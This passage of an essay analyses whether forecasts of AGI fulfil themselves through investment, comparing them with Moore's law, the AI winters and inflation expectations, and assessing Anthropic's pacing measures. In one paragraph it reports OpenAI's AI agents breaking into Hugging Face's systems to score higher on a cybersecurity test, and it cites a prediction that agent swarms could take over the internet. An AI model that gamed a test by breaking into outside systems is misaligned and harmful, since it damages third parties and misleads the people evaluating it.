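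However, it might take only one developer to build AGI, and speeding up one developer costs much less than speeding up the whole industry. At the prices Anthropic paid in the third quarter of 2026, 50% more compute would cost it about $5 billion a quarter, which a few enthusiastic investors could supply. If they backed the leading company, the pass-through could be substantial even if total investment hardly changed. But Anthropic would have to outbid other buyers, and a 20% rise in its costs would reduce the pass-through to 0.17.

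### Why delay weakens the loop

In the calculation so far, the extra compute arrives before forecasters revise their dates. In practice, a new data centre takes one to two years to build, while the AI Futures Project revises its dates every few months. A false forecast has no effect on progress until the compute arrives. Forecasters who correct half of their error every quarter would cut a 12-month error to six months, then three, and to less than one by the end of the year. By then, investors who followed them would have cancelled most of the extra orders, where their contracts allowed it.

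If forecasters count new data centres as soon as companies announce them, the extra investment supports the forecast straight away, and the error shrinks by 35% a round instead of 50%.

More importantly, forecasters often cannot see the error. Suppose AGI is really ten years away and everyone expects it in nine. They expect progress to be about 11% faster than it is, so after a year they expect a time horizon only 14% longer than the one they observe. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, thought the company might be progressing at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. An 11% difference would be too small to detect within that range, so forecasters would have a θ close to 0 for this kind of error, and it could easily last until the chips arrived.

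Errors in forecasts for near dates show up much sooner. If no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, that will be clear within about a year, probably before a data centre ordered in December 2026 has opened. The forecasts that changed most in 2026 were for near dates, so they had the least time to fulfil themselves.

### What would push the pass-through towards 1

The result depends on both how investors respond and how much time a doubling of compute saves. The next table keeps the false forecast at 12 months and changes one assumption at a time.

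| Assumption | A doubling of compute saves | Pass-through if compute doubles | Compute needed for a pass-through of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month rule | 6.2 months | 0.52 | 3.8 times the plan |
| No extra human researchers | 4.2 months | 0.35 | 7.3 times |
| Time horizon doubles every 2.5 months for reasons other than compute | 2.2 months | 0.18 | 43 times |
| Compute grows half as fast as it has | 12.4 months | 1.03 | 2 times |

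In the last row, compute grows slowly, so a developer who gets one doubling ahead of the plan is a whole year ahead instead of six months. A forecast is therefore most able to fulfil itself when investment would otherwise have been weak. If compute growth slows after 2028, as OpenAI's own projections imply, a rise in optimism then would bring AGI forward by more than the same rise today, provided suppliers could deliver the chips.

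AI that does research may hardly change the pass-through, as long as progress cannot accelerate without more compute. Suppose AI research makes every gain 2.5 times as large. A doubling of compute would then add 2.2 doublings of the time horizon instead of 0.89, but the time horizon would also double every 2.8 months instead of every seven. The extra compute would therefore still add about 6.2 months' worth of progress.

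Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as moderate evidence that AI will be able to accelerate its own progress even with compute fixed. If investors caused AI to reach that ability six months sooner, everything after it would also happen about six months sooner.

Governments can also lower the pass-through. If an early forecast also led to regulation that delayed AGI by 3.6 months, the delay would cancel the whole effect of 50% more compute.

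## Moore's law and the AI winters as precedents

Nobody has measured how strongly investors respond to AI forecasts, but Moore's law and the AI winters provide rougher evidence. Chipmakers planned for decades around Moore's law, an optimistic forecast, and chips improved roughly as it predicted. In AI, governments and companies have several times lost faith in optimistic forecasts and withdrawn funding, and researchers call the lean years that followed "AI winters". In both cases, the question is whether a different forecast would have changed the outcome.

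### How an extrapolation became a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, wrote a trade magazine article to persuade readers that chips would make electronics cheap. While writing it, he noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year. He extended the trend by ten years, from about 60 components to about 65,000. In *Gordon E. Moore*, a 1997 Scientific American interview, he admitted that he'd had no sense of how precise this extrapolation was, and that his argument hadn't needed precision.

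The forecast turned out well, and in 1975 Moore revised it. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) sets out Moore's reasoning. Since about 1960, chips had become 20 times larger and manufacturers had packed components 32 times more densely. Moore credited the rest of the growth in components per chip, a factor of about 100, to clever design. He thought better design could add little more than another factor of four, so he predicted that doubling would slow to once every two years by about 1980.

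Self-fulfilment probably played little part in the success of Moore's first forecast, which was a good estimate of what would have happened anyway. The forecast was not yet known as Moore's law, and Moore later said he doubted that anybody was planning a business around even his 1975 talk.

Expectations began to matter more around 1980, when many companies were making nearly identical memory chips. Flamm describes Moore's law in this period as a "self-reinforcing expectations mechanism".

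1. The company expects its rivals to launch a chip with four times the capacity in three years' time.
2. It cannot afford to be late, because prices fall quickly. From 1974 to 1995 memory prices fell by about 30% a year after allowing for better quality, so a company that reached the market two years late would get about half the price.
3. It therefore plans to launch in three years as well, even if it would have made more money had the whole industry moved more slowly.
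4. Its rivals reason in the same way. The new chips arrive on time, and everybody expects the next generation three years later.

Being too ambitious was also risky. When developing 64-kilobit memory chips, most American companies tried techniques they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved designs that already worked and reached the market almost two years earlier. The management scholar Ethan Mollick, who traced the history of Moore's law in 2006, thinks the whole 64-kilobit generation would have been late without Japanese competition.

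Moore gave much the same explanation in 1997. "In one respect it has become a self-fulfilling prophecy," he told Scientific American, because companies knew they had to stay on the curve to compete, so they put in the effort. He thought the law had especially helped Japanese companies, because they could see from it where the industry was going. By then the industry was spending $20–30 billion a year on research and development.

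Moore's law is more like the British convention of driving on the left than Merton's bank run, because nobody had to believe anything false. But drivers can settle on either side of the road, whereas chipmakers could keep only to a schedule their engineers could meet.

### Whether the law was as accurate as it looked

Mollick argues that the law seemed accurate partly because people restated it as the industry changed. In 1965 it described the number of components per chip at which each component was cheapest to make. By 1975 it described the most complex chips on the market, and Moore's graph left out the years 1965 to 1968, when no chip came close to the limit. In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, reprinted the graph in two widely read articles without explaining this selection, so readers saw almost twenty years of unbroken growth. Later versions covered memory chips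 and then processor speed. Moore observed that people came to use the name for almost any semiconductor trend that makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

The versions of Moore's law differ greatly. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by about 1,000, doubling every 18 months by about 100, and doubling every two years by 32. Anyone who counts growth at any of these rates as a success for the law will rarely find a failure.

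Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, goes further and denies that the law was ever valid or that it drove the industry. In one popular version, the price of computing power halves every 18 months. According to price studies he cites, desktop computers of a given quality took about 50 months to halve in price between 1976 and 1989, and still took 24 months in the late 1990s. He attributes the industry's rapid progress to unusual economic conditions, in which companies invested well ahead of demand and new uses, such as the personal computer and the internet, emerged in time to absorb the chips.

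These criticisms weaken the law's record as a forecast more than they weaken the case for the mechanism. A memory-chip company only needed to know when its rivals would launch their next chip, and a three-year rhythm was precise enough for that, even if the law didn't hold across all of computing. Mollick himself finds that memory-chip density doubled fairly steadily, about every 26 months, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s.

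Tuomi also describes a case in which expectations probably did help. In the early 1960s Noyce promised to sell Fairchild's chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected costs to fall. Low prices attract customers, and a factory wastes a smaller share of its chips as it makes more of them, so a promise like this can help bring about the expected fall in costs.

Learning of this kind could also explain Moore's law without self-fulfilling forecasts. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* presents the view of Rhines, a chip-industry executive, that the cost of an electronic switch has followed a single learning curve since the days of vacuum tubes. Solar cells, batteries and DNA sequencing have become cheaper in a similar way. But a learning curve normally links cost to the total number of units made so far, not to time. If costs fall by 25% each time total output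 doubles, that fall takes one year when companies double total output in a year, and three years when they take three. How fast companies expand depends partly on what they expect to sell, so forecasts can still affect the speed of progress.

### What the roadmaps added

No chipmaker could keep up with Moore's law alone, because each generation of chips needed new machines and materials from other companies. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore designed the law as a management tool. Moore used it to drive innovation at Fairchild and Intel, to sell their chips and to beat their competitors. He also promoted it throughout the industry, because Intel depended on its suppliers to keep up. The law therefore held partly because Moore's companies planned to meet it. The forecast itself had an effect where suppliers developed machines earlier because of it.

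The American chip industry began writing down its timetable in 1992. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a workshop chaired by Moore at which about 200 people from companies, universities and government worked out what the next 15 years of chips would require. When the industry updated this roadmap in 1994, many experts doubted that the pace could last another 15 years. But nobody could agree on how to predict a slowdown, so the organisers assumed that chips would keep quadrupling in complexity every three years. The American government then used the roadmap to help decide which research to fund.

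Later roadmaps gave each technical requirement a colour, as Kyu explains in *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*. White meant that manufacturers had a solution, yellow that they knew of one but had not perfected it, and red that nobody knew how to meet the requirement. Engineers called the red boxes the "red brick wall". In 2001 the wall for shrinking memory cells, which each store one bit, was 12 years away. Researchers could see that scaling down the existing design would not be enough, so they started early on a radically different transistor. Manufacturers had it ready by 2013, barely in time.

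The red boxes helped to prevent failures by forecasting them. This is the best evidence that the roadmaps led to progress that physics and demand alone would not have produced. The new transistor was physically possible and customers wanted more memory, but without a shared timetable researchers would have had less reason to start work a decade before anyone needed the result. Kyu finds that such breakthroughs typically took 12 to 15 years.

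The roadmaps' effect on the overall pace is less clear. The 1994 edition projected a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years, but the next one arrived a year early, and the 1997 edition switched to a two-year interval. If the roadmaps caused all of this change, they would have put chips four years ahead after eight years, because the same four generations would otherwise have taken twelve. Flamm doubts that they caused all of it, since Korean and Taiwanese companies were becoming serious competitors, which gave everybody a reason to hurry. He adds that it may be impossible to separate the benefits of coordination from the effect of announcing a faster schedule, which could have convinced suppliers that the pace was about to increase.

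Companies also ignored the roadmap when they could do better. The 1999 edition called for a return to a longer cycle, but the next generation arrived in 2001, two years after the last. If expectations alone had set the pace, that generation would have come later. The pass-through was therefore below 1, at least for a forecast that companies could profit from beating.

### When chips approached physical limits

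Chips fell behind Moore's law despite widespread belief in it. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. ASML, the Dutch company that makes machines for printing circuits onto chips, explains in *The ongoing evolution of Moore's Law* (2022) that this relationship weakened in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking at the same pace, but chip performance improved more slowly.

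Memory cells later fell behind on size as well. According to figures collected by Kyu, the 2011 roadmap set a target of 1,300 square nanometres per cell for 2017. The 2017 roadmap put that year's cell at 2,650 square nanometres, about twice the target, and projected cells below 1,300 only by 2021. The red brick wall was now four years away instead of twelve. The industry's leading experts had set the earlier targets, and companies could not meet them despite having every reason to.

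Rising costs probably weakened the mechanism too. The price of a new chip factory doubled about every four years and reached $14 billion in 2015, so fewer companies could afford to compete at the leading edge, and those that remained had fewer rivals to keep up with. In the later paper *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm writes that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30% a year "as long as it continued".

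### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Conversely, a pessimistic forecast might slow progress by cutting off funding, and the AI winters are a test of this. The first winter was in machine translation. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated about 60 Russian sentences into English using a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that computers might be translating in important fields within three to five years. American agencies spent about $20 million on the research over the next decade.

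In 1966 ALPAC, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost about twice as much. It saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, and found that the government already had enough human translators. It recommended that the government instead fund basic research in linguistics and tools to help translators. Federal funding for machine translation then largely stopped for more than a decade.

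Progress had stalled before the cut. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, one of the first full-time researchers in the field, concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen". To translate it, a computer has to know that a box fits into a child's playpen but not into a writing pen, and nobody knew how to give a computer all the knowledge of this kind it would need.

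Useful machine translation would probably not have arrived much sooner if ALPAC had been more optimistic and the money had continued. Work went on anyway, and the US Air Force began using Systran in 1970. By the late 1970s a Canadian system was translating weather forecasts. The approach that led towards today's systems learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules. IBM researchers developed it in the late 1980s, using the English and French records of the Canadian parliament and far more computing power than anyone had in 1966.

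### The Lighthill report

The applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research. In his 1973 report, he wrote that respected scientists had told him to expect an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s, and perhaps one that exceeded human intelligence by 2000. He found that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised". Methods that worked on small problems failed on larger ones because the number of possibilities a computer had to search grew explosively.

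British funding shrank, and AI research survived in only a few universities, including Edinburgh and Sussex. Accounts of the cuts rarely give their size. Lighthill described disappointments that had already happened, so the cuts again followed stalled progress. His report may not have been the main cause of the cuts. The historian Jon Agar has found that the council steered Lighthill in a particular direction before he wrote the report. If the council already had doubts, it might have cut the money anyway.

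The cuts also drove some research abroad. Geoffrey Hinton was studying neural networks at Edinburgh when the report appeared. After his doctorate he had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California. In 1986 he co-wrote a paper that popularised backpropagation, the method developers still use to train neural networks. Pessimism about AI therefore probably fulfilled itself more in Britain than worldwide.

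### The collapse of expert systems

Investment in AI recovered in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists. By 1986 one of them was saving the computer maker Digital Equipment an estimated $40 million a year by checking customers' orders. In 1982 Japan started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Fear of falling behind helped persuade the United States to spend about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing programme over the next decade, and Britain to set up a £350 million programme of its own. An ambitious vision of future computers had attracted investment even in Britain, which had cut AI research ten years before.

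But the money did not produce the promised capability. Expert systems failed on cases that their rules did not cover, and they became harder to maintain as the rules multiplied. In 1987 the market of about half a billion dollars for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems collapsed, because cheaper general-purpose machines had caught up. Around the same time DARPA, the American military's research agency, sharply reduced its support for AI in favour of fields that its new computing head, Jacob Schwartz, thought more promising. Japan's project spent about $400 million and ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

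Here too the cuts followed disappointment. If investors had kept believing in expert systems, they would mostly have paid for more programs with the same weaknesses. The forecasts strongly affected investment, but the investment did little to improve capability, so the pass-through from forecasts to capability was small. Longer support might have helped other approaches, such as neural networks, but these also needed more computing power. The neural network that won over many researchers in 2012 ran on two graphics chips designed for computer games.

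### How far the precedents apply to AI today

Moore's law and the AI winters cannot show how strongly forecasts usually affect technology, because people remember both for their outcomes. Moore's law is famous because chips kept improving for so long, and the AI winters because the forecasts before them failed. A fair sample would also include confident forecasts that attracted money but are now forgotten.

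Moore's law is also an unusually favourable case. Engineers had a theory of how transistors behave as they shrink, so they could calculate many years ahead what each generation would require, and compare the previous forecast with the chips on sale. Nobody can write a comparable list of requirements for AGI, so suppliers would get much less guidance from a shared date for it.

Pessimism about AI might do more damage now than it did during the AI winters. In the 1970s and 1980s, chips kept improving regardless of what people thought of AI, because customers bought computers for other purposes. AI developers now buy so many chips that a loss of confidence in AI could also slow investment in the chip factories that later progress depends on. However, governments paid for much of the early research and could end it by cutting a budget, whereas today's largest investors also have revenue from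 customers.

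## Where the comparison with inflation fails

The comparison between AI forecasts and inflation expectations is an argument from analogy. Expected inflation can largely fulfil itself, so forecasts of AI progress may do the same if they share the features that make inflation expectations powerful. The argument needs four premises:

1. The people who hold the forecast control the outcome.
2. Acting on the forecast is enough to make it come true.
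3. Nothing real fixes the level of the outcome, so very different forecasts could each come true.
4. The outcome responds before people have had time to change their forecasts.

If one of these were false, forecasts could still affect AI progress, but evidence about inflation would be a poorer guide to the size of the effect.

### Who controls the outcome

If every firm expects 5% inflation and raises its prices by 5%, inflation is 5% without anyone else having to act. But investors in AI control only how much money they supply. What the money achieves depends on chipmakers, electricity companies, regulators and researchers, who may hold different forecasts.

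The premise fits the heads of AI companies better, because they both hold forecasts and direct the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted AGI within a few years, and his company has compute commitments of $895.4 billion, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A leading AI company can noticeably speed up the whole field, whereas a single bakery has almost no influence on a country's inflation rate.

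These companies also put pressure on each other, because one that slows down alone falls behind, much as a bakery that keeps its prices down alone loses money. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, though both would gain if both cooperated. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down alone.

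A bakery can decide to charge 5% more, but Anthropic can't decide that its next model will be 5% more capable, because company leaders control effort and not results. The premise therefore holds for spending on AI but not for capability.

### Whether acting on the forecast is enough

A baker who expects inflation can raise the price of bread just by changing the label. Investors who expect AI progress can buy chips, but this may not produce more capable AI, because the chips may sit idle for lack of electricity or researchers may spend a year on an idea that doesn't work.

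One could object that compute has produced capability so regularly that the distinction hardly matters. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that doubling a developer's compute would multiply its models' time horizon by 1.85. If chip prices rose by 20%, doubling the budget would still multiply the time horizon by nearly 1.6. Price rises can also fail to last, as the Italian survey showed.

A harder problem is the size of the response. A baker who expects 5% inflation knows roughly how much to raise prices, but an investor who expects AGI in 2030 doesn't know how much compute would bring it about by then, because nobody knows how much AGI requires. The investor spends whatever seems profitable, and it would be a coincidence if that were just enough to produce AGI in 2030.

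There is reason to expect a pass-through near 1 for inflation, because each firm can raise its own prices by the expected amount. No similar mechanism moves the pass-through for AI towards 1, so it has to be estimated from how much investment responds to forecasts and how much time the extra compute saves.

### Whether anything real fixes the level

If every price and wage doubled, people could buy the same things as before, which is why, in Werning's model, any steady inflation rate can sustain itself. A shared belief that an AI system can do a month's bookkeeping, however, doesn't make it able to. Physics limits what chips can do, and the necessary algorithms may not have been discovered.

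More than one date for AGI could still be self-fulfilling, because beliefs could affect how fast compute grows each year, and small differences in growth add up. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI requires seven more doublings of compute, and that better algorithms come only from experiments that use this compute.

- If optimism keeps compute doubling every seven months, AGI arrives in about four years, around the start of 2031.
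- If pessimism freezes spending at today's level, compute still grows about 1.5-fold a year as chips improve. Seven doublings then take twelve years, and AGI arrives around the end of 2038.
- To put AGI off until the end of 2044, investors would have to cut their spending by about 13% every year.

Dates eight years apart could therefore both come true, which makes AI forecasts look more like inflation expectations than the physics suggests. However, a forecast fulfils itself only if believing it leads to the spending it assumes. People who expected AGI in 2038 would have to freeze their budgets now, even though their customers were asking for more computing power. Both dates also assume that AGI requires the same seven doublings. If it required thirty, optimism would not produce it by 2031.

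Physical limits therefore give capability a real anchor that inflation lacks, but nobody knows where those limits are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings at Anthropic puts self-improving AI less than a year away. If that is right, the limits lie far beyond today's systems and will do little to correct forecasts soon.

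### How quickly the outcome responds

A shop can change a price overnight, and the government publishes the inflation rate within weeks, but adding compute usually takes years. Leicht, in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, points out that the people who license power supplies and expand chip factories determine years' compute supply well in advance, and he thinks they are still too sceptical about future demand. When AI investors suddenly become more optimistic, the compute available is therefore still limited by decisions that more cautious people made earlier.

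A single company can expand faster by renting existing chips. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which took it from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to an operating loss of $567 million. But other customers could have rented those chips, so part of Anthropic's gain was compute that others went without.

A forecast can fulfil itself even if investment responds slowly, provided people believe it for long enough. Chipmakers spent about three years on each generation of memory chips and still kept to their shared timetable because they went on believing in it. Forecasts of AGI seldom last that long. The median date on Metaculus moved later and then back again in less time than it takes to build some data centres.

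### Why AI share prices fit better

The premises describe AI share prices much better than AI capability. The people who expect a share to rise are the ones who bid for it, and paying more for a share raises its price by definition, within seconds. Profits eventually limit what a company is worth, but only weakly when they are years away, as the valuations of AI companies without products show. The comparison with inflation could therefore hold for the stock market even if it fails for the technology.

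Share prices and the pace of development can even move in opposite directions. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. The company's shares had dipped below their initial offering price of $83 the week before. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that they rose by about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news. Investors may have welcomed the extra caution, hoped for new laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals, or reacted to something else, and one morning's trading isn't enough to tell which.

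### Gains that outlast the forecast

Inflation tends to fall when people stop expecting it to be high. If people stop expecting fast AI progress, progress may slow, but existing AI systems do not become less capable, because developers keep the models they have trained and the algorithms they have found.

Strictly, capability corresponds to the level of prices, and the pace of AI progress to inflation. Like capability, prices do not usually go back down. In the earlier example with a pass-through of 0.5, a single surge in demand left them about 4% higher permanently. But a higher price level matters little once wages have caught up, whereas a higher level of capability is what the investors paid for. If a boom ended in bankruptcies, its models would remain, though its chips would be out of date within a few years.

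People also need to believe a forecast of AGI only until AGI exists, whereas inflation stays at 5% only while they keep expecting something close to 5%. A few years of mistaken optimism about AI, say four, could therefore have a permanent result.

On the other hand, much of the AI progress that optimistic investors funded would have happened later anyway, whereas expectations that add two points to this year's inflation do not make inflation in 2029 two points lower. A forecast that attracts 50% more compute brings an advance forward by perhaps 3.6 months. "AGI will arrive in 2030" could therefore be a self-fulfilling forecast even if "AGI will arrive" is not. Self-fulfilment is easier when investors only have to change the date, but it is also less important unless the date itself matters.

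Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, provided researchers used the time to make AI systems behave as intended. If he is right, even a forecast whose only effect was to make AI reach those levels sooner could do serious harm.

### How central banks hold inflation down

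In modern economies, the central bank's job is to stop expectations of high inflation from fulfilling themselves. It announces a target, often 2%, and raises interest rates when it expects inflation to exceed the target. Loans become more expensive, people and firms spend less, and weaker demand holds prices down.

The central bank has to raise interest rates by more than inflation has risen. If inflation and interest rates go up by one percentage point each, the real cost of borrowing stays the same, because borrowers repay their loans in money that has lost value faster. Under the economist John Taylor's rule, the bank therefore raises its rate by 1.5 points for each extra point of inflation.

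This lowers the pass-through. Suppose that firms pass expected inflation on in full, so that *g* is 1, and that for each point of expected inflation above the target the bank weakens demand enough to take half a point off actual inflation:

net pass-through = 1 − 0.5 = 0.5

Excess inflation then fades, as in the earlier example where *g* was 0.5. If firms trust the bank to act, they may not raise their forecasts, and the bank then has less to do.

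AI has no equivalent of a central bank's inflation target. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed, in one country or worldwide. In principle, a government could announce such a level and a date, as a central bank announces its target. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have proposed an agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training. Verification is a key part of their proposal because the two governments do not trust each other.

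No such agreement exists. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of progress, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them. The former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that the world needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Inflation targets also depend on policy being predictable and verifiable. Firms could hardly base their prices on a target if the central bank raised interest rates only in response to a scare, and by unpredictable amounts.

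### What slows AI development instead

Without a target, companies and governments have slowed AI through separate decisions, but not all of these were caused by forecasts. OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reports. These were reactions to what AI had already done or could already do, so they would probably have happened even if nobody had published a date for AGI.

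The government's restrictions also applied only to releasing models, not to research. A company that can't sell its newest model loses income, but it may have more chips for experiments.

Amodei's actions come closer to a self-defeating forecast. When he called for a slowdown in September, he gave the Hugging Face attack as one reason, but he also predicted that a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In November, he proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and said Anthropic had already delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that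 advance capability to projects such as alignment. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining probably had very little effect on when dangerous AI arrives, because the company's other research continued in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median effect of 2 to 3 days from the AI Futures Project's model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that hardly slows the field.

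Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that improves later models. Amodei suggests that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a wait would delay superintelligence. The table shows their results next to those of Lifland, who assumes that the wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research.

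| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

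If forecasts moved 12 months earlier and one of these measures were the only response, these estimates imply a pass-through of about −0.01 for the six-week delay, −0.04 for the 14-day wait and −0.17 for the 60- to 90-day wait. A law requiring the longest wait would therefore roughly cancel the effect of 25% more compute, while 1% more compute would be enough to cancel the six-week delay. The comparison is rough, because it combines different models and because extra compute saves less time when other things are speeding up progress.

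Some critics think the measures are far too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level. Even if each 14-day wait delayed the next generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be 84 days. Gould and Bostock likewise conclude that the current proposals would not provide the year or two that Amodei wants.

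In one respect Anthropic has behaved rather like a central bank, which raises interest rates when it forecasts inflation, without waiting for it to arrive. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that is met when AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. On 9 November the company wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet this threshold, though it was uncertain about this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the next day the company told investors it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

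Even so, Anthropic may have acted late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic (2023) also calls the policy "a voluntary framework", and the company brought three new versions of it into force between late April and early July 2026. Even if the changes were minor, a promise that the company can rewrite at will does little to anchor other people's expectations.

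### Leicht's argument that fast progress slows itself

Leicht thinks AI progress may be "homeostatic", meaning that it regulates itself as the body regulates its temperature. Very fast progress would then meet resistance even if no government or company had planned to slow it. He describes three sources of this resistance.

One is organisational. A company whose products suddenly become popular has to hire marketing, legal and customer support staff, and its leaders have less time for research. Leicht considers this the weakest of the three.

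Compute is scarce as well, so chips that serve customers are not available for research. If AI agents could work on a task for twice as long and people used them twice as often, the agents would need four times the compute. Governments would also have to divide their chips between research and running existing systems, because a system worth racing for would also be worth using throughout the armed forces.

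The last source is public backlash, which Leicht expects to be worse when change is faster. The sudden automation of weaving led to violent uprisings, while agriculture changed slowly enough for workers to move to cities and find other jobs. He thinks American politicians would give in to pressure to restrict AI, because anyone who resisted it would give their opponents an opportunity.

These frictions grow with the actual speed of progress, whatever caused it. If they cancelled a third of every gain, a pass-through of 0.3 would fall to 0.2 but stay positive. A law passed in response to the forecast itself, however, could make the pass-through negative, because it might slow development before investors' money had any effect.

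Anthropic's experience counts against the organisational friction, the idea that serving customers slows research. The company took in $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, yet by METR's estimate its progress was speeding up. Serving customers can also help research, because the revenue pays for chips. Leicht partly accepts this, arguing that developers will have to sell useful products to justify the investment they need.

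He also concedes that his argument will not persuade anyone who expects AI to speed up AI research dramatically. He doubted that more research engineers, human or artificial, would help much, since many companies with capable engineers had made no great advances. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic is strong evidence against that view.

Backlash is harder to judge. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), over 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and a scientific consensus that it is safe. But signing a letter takes little effort, and neither the letter nor local opposition to data centres has slowed AI much yet. Leicht expects the worst backlash only after AI has disrupted many people's lives, so the weak backlash so far is consistent with his prediction.

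### Whether warnings speed AI up or slow it down

A forecast that AI will soon be dangerous is also a forecast that it will soon be powerful, and it can give people a reason to build it. Amodei, for example, came to believe that AI carried serious risks, and he helped to found an AI company on the theory that a careful developer could push the others to raise their standards. He acknowledges that this works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still opposes a pause, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

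Some people suspect that the warnings are not sincere. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). But if the warnings mainly served to attract investors, Anthropic would have had good reason to stress them in its prospectus. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and he thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

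The effect of a warning depends largely on whether the people who believe it can act together. A company acting alone may conclude that it should hurry to stay ahead of less careful rivals, but the same warning would be a reason to slow down if all the companies could do so at once. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and their companies went on building more capable models. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

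So far, warnings have probably sped AI up more than they have slowed it. The six-week delay saved only a few days, and very little extra competition would outweigh that. Anthropic has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count. Without Anthropic, investors might have put much of that money into other AI companies, but even a small net increase in compute would have had a larger effect than the delay.

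A binding international agreement could reverse this balance. If governments delayed superintelligence by ten years, investors would need more than 600,000 times the planned compute to make up the lost time under the six-month rule. Forecasts that led to such an agreement would defeat themselves, unless the forecasters had allowed for the agreement, as Lifland and colleagues did with their 2027 date.
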